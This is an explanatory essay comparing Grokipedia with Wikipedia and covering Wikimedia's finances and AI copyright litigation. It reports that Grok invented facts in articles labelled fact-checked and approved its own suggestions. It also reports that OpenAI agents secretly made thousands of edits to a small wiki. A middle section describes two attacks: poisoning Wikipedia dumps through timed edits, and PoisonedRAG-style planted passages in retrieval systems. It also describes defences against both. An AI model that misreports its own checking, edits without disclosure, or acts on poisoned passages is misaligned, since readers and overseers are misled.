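Grokipedia does some things better than Wikipedia. Its 100 most-cited websites include 19 academic ones, compared with two for Wikipedia, which prefers secondary sources such as newspapers. Grokipedia's article on the actress Ellen David replaced a long sentence of film titles with a readable summary and a table. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes many Grokipedia articles as thorough and well structured, although its main findings are critical.

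In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) compares the two encyclopedias' articles about him. He reports that Wikipedia's had 700 words and no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's had 5,600 words and at least 32 errors, although it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Seven of the errors were fabrications, such as an award he never won.

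A second Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002. According to the article, he managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later won a Pulitzer Prize for journalism. The same entity-linking problem affects Wikidata queries, but here the mistake is in the knowledge base itself.

### Does Grokipedia lean right?

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians in the two encyclopedias. For every sentence, a language model trained on political text estimated how likely it was that the author supported conservatives, and how likely that the author supported liberals. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each biography and calculated

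lean = average probability of a conservative author − average probability of a liberal author

shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

A positive shift means that Grokipedia's version reads as more conservative than Wikipedia's. In February 2026 the shift was positive for 89% of the Republicans, and their average shift was 0.126. The average for Democrats was only 0.001.

The pattern became clearer when Koch and Posztos used the voting records of 1,022 members and former members of Congress. A standard score places each of them on a scale on which liberals have negative values and conservatives positive ones. The shift roughly followed a straight line:

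shift ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The line gives a shift of 0.18 to the right for a conservative with a score of 0.5, 0.05 to the left for a liberal at −0.5, and no shift at about −0.3. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' positions in both directions instead of favouring a party. That fits most of the data, but the exaggeration isn't symmetrical, because the line also gives a shift of 0.067 to the right for a politician with a score of zero. In a set of 98,013 biographies, mostly of people outside US politics, the average shift was only 0.002.

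Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee had no significant extra shift. That comparison involved only 58 politicians, so it could have missed a small effect.

The biggest weakness is that the classifier can't distinguish taking sides from describing somebody's views. Grokipedia's sentence about the Heartbeat Bill calls DeWine a "longstanding pro-life advocate", and these words moved the estimated probability of a conservative author from almost 0 to almost 1, though the description may be accurate. People would have to read and judge each sentence to find out how much of the shift is bias.

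An earlier comparison, which Vlahos and colleagues summarise, found that Grokipedia was slightly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia, though both mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way. If that is right, rewriting Wikipedia with a model has removed less of its alleged bias than Musk promised.

### Who corrects Grokipedia

A reader who finds a mistake on Grokipedia can submit a correction through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects it. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes, far less than an argument on a Wikipedia talk page. Columbia Journalism Review found in February 2026 that Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. This self-review provides little protection against errors, like having a model check a graph that shares its errors.

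DiResta and Robertson then found that the reviews had stopped altogether. They had noticed suggestions waiting for more than six weeks and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June, and it stayed in the queue too.

They then looked for the most popular pages, where any activity would be easiest to see. Grokipedia has no public ranking, so they typed the 10,000 most common words in its page titles into the search box and collected the pages it suggested. This gave them over 300,000 pages, of which 34,519 had at least one proposed edit. Among 225,496 proposals, they found no decision from the previous three months. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April and none of the later ones.

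DiResta and Robertson compared saved copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April to check whether Grok was still changing articles unseen after the public queue stopped. They found no changes to the text. Spam didn't explain the halt, since 97% of the proposals were factual updates and Grok had previously accepted about three-quarters of them. They couldn't establish the reason, and xAI hadn't announced the halt.

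They also found the edit log unreliable. xAI seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March. After that, many suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared as rejected, even where the articles still included them. Updates resumed in late September, about five months after they stopped.

A frozen encyclopedia can still supply chatbots with answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count by Ahrefs, a web analytics company, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. Grokipedia's influence is therefore comparatively small, but it could matter when a person or event has few other sources. While the reviews were suspended, people with false claims in their entries had no working way to correct them.

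In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) also compared the two encyclopedias. In the version published in 2026, they argue that Wikipedia's openness lets people see and dispute its bias, whereas Grokipedia hides bias inside a model's behaviour. Much of this difference comes from how xAI runs the site. A company could use a model to write drafts and still publish a complete history, explain each decision, and let people overrule the model.

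### Tampering with the source

Openness also lets people insert false statements on purpose. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia releases copies of its text on a predictable schedule, and that many developers train on them. A false edit made just before a page is copied could remain in the released version even if volunteers removed it from the website within minutes. As in the medical experiments with poisoned training data, a small amount of text could then affect a model long after the page was corrected.

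The researchers suggested making the timing of the copies less predictable, or including an edit only after it had survived for a while. A waiting period gives editors time to catch vandalism, but it also delays genuine news. With a one-week wait, a copy made the day after Keiko Fujimori's inauguration would still have listed her predecessor as president of Peru.

*PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 study, demonstrated a related weakness in retrieval systems. The researchers planted a few passages in a very large collection, each written to match a particular question and suggest a false answer. The retriever often ranked these passages above genuine ones, and the model then gave the false answer. This could happen even if the rest of the collection was accurate.

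Later defences mostly aim to keep a single passage from determining the answer. Some systems have the model answer from each passage separately, then check whether the answers agree. Others filter out suspicious passages or give more weight to trusted sources. Agreement helps only if the passages come from independent sources, so a system that counted Wikipedia and a Grokipedia copy of the same article as two sources would be easier to fool. Restricting retrieval to a curated source makes it harder to plant a passage, as long as enough people are watching the pages.

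Small wikis may not have enough people for that. In 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

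## Wikimedia's terms for AI companies: access, load and payment

A wiki needs people to watch its pages, and those people usually arrive as readers. Someone searches for a subject, opens a Wikipedia article, and notices a mistake to fix or a banner asking for money. A few of these readers become editors or donors, and their work and money improve the articles, which attracts more readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, relies mostly on donations to pay for servers and staff.

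In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a report from the think tank Open Future and Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) point out that nobody negotiated this cycle. Google sent Wikipedia most of its readers and donated more than $10 million, but no contract required it to do either. In 2012 Google began showing Wikipedia's content directly in search results, which gave people less reason to click, and chatbots now do the same on a larger scale. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that nobody has measured precisely how much the cycle is worth to Wikipedia, and that a loss of editors because of AI is still hypothetical.

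### More machines and fewer readers

Human page views across all Wikipedias fell by 8% in 2025 and by an average of 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. The total for May 2026 was 12.4 billion, the lowest for any month since the Foundation began collecting this data in 2015.

Automated programs now account for about 35% of page views. Some are crawlers for search engines or AI developers, and others fetch single pages while a chatbot answers a question. Views from programs that identify themselves as crawlers peaked at 5.9 billion in October 2023 and had fallen to 3.5 billion by March 2026. Views from automated programs that don't identify themselves peaked at 4.5 billion in September 2025. Both counts have fallen from their peaks, so the automated share remains high partly because people are reading less.

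Automated visits also cost more to serve. The Foundation keeps copies of popular pages on servers near readers, but crawlers often request pages that hardly anyone reads, which must come from its main data centres. Programs cause 65% of this expensive traffic, about three and a half times as much per page view as people do. The bandwidth used for downloads has grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because programs copy files from Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's collection of images and other media.

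AI's contribution to the fall in readership is harder to determine. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite an analysis in which Google sent Wikipedia 22% fewer visits in 2025 than in 2022, enough to explain nearly all of the decline. They also report that search engines' share of human visits fell from 48% to 36%. These figures probably come from different counts, since a 22% drop in search visits alone would have left the share at about 42%. The comparison also starts in 2022, two years before Google launched AI Overviews.

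Studies of individual searches give clearer evidence. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), people visit the listed sources half as often after reading an AI summary. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite a Pew Research Center study that had a similar result and found that 1% of people clicked a link inside the summary.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tested the effect on Wikipedia by comparing each English article's monthly search visits with those of its German or French version, before and after AI Overviews appeared. If, for example, visits to an English article fell by 12% and visits to its German version fell by 4%, they would attribute roughly the 8-point difference to the summaries. Changes that affect all languages equally, such as a general move to video, would cancel out.

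This comparison probably understates the effect on a reader who sees a summary, because Google showed summaries for only some searches and introduced them first in the United States, while many readers of English Wikipedia live elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite the study as evidence that Wikipedia benefits less and less from Google. AI answers are therefore probably a major cause of the decline, but the Foundation's staff also blame social media, and Wikipedia has been slow to offer the video and quick answers that many people now prefer.

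### What the licences allow

Copyright gives the Foundation little control over most of this reuse, because the projects' licences allow it. An AI company can copy and sell the Wikidata statement that Keiko Fujimori is president of Peru without crediting Wikidata. If it copies a paragraph from Wikipedia's article about her, the licence requires it to credit the source. If it publishes an adapted version of the paragraph, it must also release that version under the same licence, a condition called *share-alike*.

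Medical knowledge bases often have stricter terms.

| Resource | Terms | What an AI company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Public domain dedication (CC0) | Nothing |
| Wikipedia | Attribution and share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Give credit, indicate changes, and share adaptations under the same licence |
| UMLS | Free licence from the US National Library of Medicine | Accept the terms, report on its use, and follow extra rules for some of the vocabularies |
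| SNOMED CT | Licence from its owner, SNOMED International, or a national body | Get a licence, and pay fees in some countries outside the membership |
| Journals used by OpenEvidence | Private agreements | Negotiate with each publisher |

SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary for health records, and the UMLS includes it. Member countries pay for its upkeep, so its curators have a steadier income than a project funded by donations. But under this arrangement, outsiders can't freely republish what they use. Researchers rebuilding the training questions of Kansal and Jha from the full UMLS would first have to accept its licence.

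Private agreements restrict access further. OpenEvidence's deals with publishers, including the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, give journals a reason to keep paying editors. But a competitor without an agreement can't ground its answers in the same text, and a reader without a subscription may be unable to check a citation. News publishers have made similar deals. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) describes one from May 2024, under which ChatGPT is supposed to link to The Atlantic when it cites the magazine's articles.

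### Selling delivery of free content

The Wikimedia Foundation can't charge for permission it has already given, so it charges companies for more convenient access to Wikimedia content. Wikimedia Enterprise, launched in 2021, sells a structured feed of the same content that anyone can download for free. The feed is easier to process, and it brings the Foundation some money from companies that would otherwise crawl its sites.

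Google was the first customer. In January 2026 the Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. According to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*, the Amazon and Meta partnerships already existed but hadn't been public. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not on the list in July 2026.

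Wikimedia Enterprise reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, up 148% from the year before, and expenses of $4.4 million. This was its first full year of profit, and the service has now repaid the Foundation's initial investment. Enterprise brought in 4% of the Foundation's total revenue, which implies a total of about $208 million. A 2% fall in the Foundation's other revenue would cancel out Enterprise's $3.9 million surplus. Enterprise's revenue has probably grown since then, because several of the partners signed up later.

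Donations had not collapsed by then either. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reported that the Foundation's total revenue for the same year was a record. The fall in readership may take longer to affect donations, or loyal donors may keep giving even if they visit less often. The available accounts don't yet show the financial damage that the Foundation fears.

Some volunteers have worried since the launch that large customers might gain influence over the projects. Paying doesn't give a company any say over articles, because volunteers decide what goes in them. But if the Foundation depended on a few customers, it could find it harder to oppose them in court or slow down their crawlers. Others object to the exchange itself. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue that a few rich firms are turning volunteers' work into private models worth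 billions, and call for a settlement among many stakeholders.

### The brief of 29 October 2026

The Foundation has also tried to influence the law. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now handling that lawsuit and about a dozen similar ones. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide without a trial whether the companies' copying was *fair use*, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission.

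Courts consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Much of the argument is about whether a use is *transformative*, meaning it gives the copied material a new purpose.

On 29 October the Foundation submitted a brief supporting neither side. Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the brief treats three acts separately.

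| Act | The Foundation's position | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a page from a website | Not a "use" in itself | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Training a model on the copy | Probably fair use | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Fetching a page and reproducing it in an answer | Probably not fair use | The publishers |

The publishers want to hold OpenAI liable for the first act, merely acquiring the text. The Foundation answers that a court should judge what somebody does with a copy. On the second act, training, it argues that trained models have many valuable uses that don't replace the original text. It gives examples from its own sites, where models help editors and look for illegally posted personal information. A ruling that training is never fair use would block such tools too.

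Retrieval is different because the author's wording goes into the prompt and can appear in the answer. The reader then gets the content without visiting the site, which interrupts the exchange between authors and their audience. If this isn't fair use, a company needs permission, which for Wikipedia means following the licence.

If a chatbot fetches Wikipedia's article on Fujimori and repeats two paragraphs, it would have to credit Wikipedia and keep the text under the open licence. If it only states when Fujimori took office, neither requirement would apply, because copyright doesn't cover facts. For the same reason, and because of the public domain dedication, the ruling would hardly affect systems that query Wikidata. Close paraphrases fall somewhere between repeating text and stating facts. Share-alike also causes a problem when a chatbot blends Wikipedia's wording with a newspaper's,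 since the newspaper is unlikely to agree to an open licence for the result.

The rule might also discourage grounding. If developers could train on a page for free but needed permission to retrieve it, they would have a reason to let models answer from their weights, where errors are harder to trace and correct. This incentive is weak for Wikipedia, because crediting it is easy and well-designed grounded systems credit their sources anyway. It is stronger for newspapers and journals that charge for retrieval. It would be strongest for small developers, who can't afford dozens of agreements.

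### How the parties and critics see it

Neither side's position matches the Foundation's. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI maintains that both the training and the use of its models are fair, because they don't substitute for the originals. It welcomes the briefs supporting fair use but doesn't mention the Foundation's. The New York Times denies that training is transformative, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). It also argues that two California rulings in favour of AI companies don't apply, because the authors in those cases hadn't shown that the models' output competed with their work. Its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) describes months of trying to negotiate fair payment.

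The US government's position on training is close to the Foundation's. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* summarises the government's position as a request to judge each use separately and to distinguish internal training from public output.

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November, though accepting a brief doesn't mean agreeing with it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the publishers, argues that a strong market for licences for training text already exists. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible, and that agreements for access don't prove a wider market. Wikimedia Enterprise sells access of the kind Sag describes, since its customers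 pay for a feed of text they already have permission to use.

Critics of fair use also cite Wikipedia. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) objects to counting AI's benefits but not the harm to the sources it depends on, such as Wikipedia. The Foundation shares the concern but wants a narrower remedy, perhaps because Wikipedia also needs fair use and a broad ruling against chatbots' output could hurt it. In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss claims that ChatGPT's summaries of novels infringed copyright. Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, warns that the same reasoning would put Wikipedia's own summaries of fiction at risk.

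### Remedies beyond the courtroom

A favourable ruling would not pay for servers or bring readers back. The Wikimedia Foundation already limits some crawlers, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Its plan for 2026–27 promises more protection against abusive bots, more income from Enterprise and its endowment, and support for reuse that gives something back to Wikipedia. Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the Foundation presented its strategy for surviving when people get Wikipedia's content through chatbots at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, in July 2026.

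Tarkowski and Valdelli consider measures like these necessary but too defensive. Closing off content protects the servers but undermines the project's purpose, while leaving everything open lets companies take without giving back. They propose that, by 2030, large-scale access should depend on commitments such as visible credit and support for the projects. By the same date, they also want AI tools and reader-facing services built with public and non-profit developers, so that people can get answers from a system that sends them back to Wikipedia.

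The conditions would be hard to enforce through copyright. The Foundation can't withdraw the licences on text it has already published, and Wikidata's public-domain dedication imposes no conditions on reuse. The Foundation can set conditions for using its own servers and paid feeds, but a company could use an existing copy or get one from somebody else. That copy would go out of date, so the Foundation has the most bargaining power over companies that need fresh content for retrieval.

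One of the cheaper proposals is for AI companies to tell Wikimedia what users ask about, which answers they rate poorly, and where coverage is thin. This could directly improve the knowledge base, because editors could work on the gaps that matter most to readers. Companies would have to remove personal information first, and they may not want competitors to see what their users ask.

Building a public AI model is the most expensive proposal. Tarkowski and Valdelli accept that no Wikimedia organisation could afford to build a leading model alone, and want to share the cost with projects such as Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model. At Wikimania they helped start a coalition for this work. Open Future's *Launch of Mosaic* (2026) describes its members as organisations that look after shared knowledge and build public AI. Even a good model would have to win users from ChatGPT and Google, and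 if it answered their questions well, they might have little reason to open an article.

Tarkowski and Valdelli's warning that Wikimedia will decline as Stack Overflow did if it doesn't act is too strong. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answered each other's questions, and monthly questions fell by more than 75% after AI coding tools appeared. Wikipedia's readership has fallen much less, and most people read it without asking anyone for help. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot no longer needs to post the question, but somebody still has to update the Wikipedia articles that chatbots use.

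Smaller projects have less time and money to find a solution. OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made world map, has seen coordinated copying from 100,000 internet addresses in one week. In a 2025 survey of 43 museums, libraries and other heritage institutions, 27 blamed AI training bots for recent surges in traffic. Few of them have a paid service like Wikimedia Enterprise or lawyers who can file a brief in New York.
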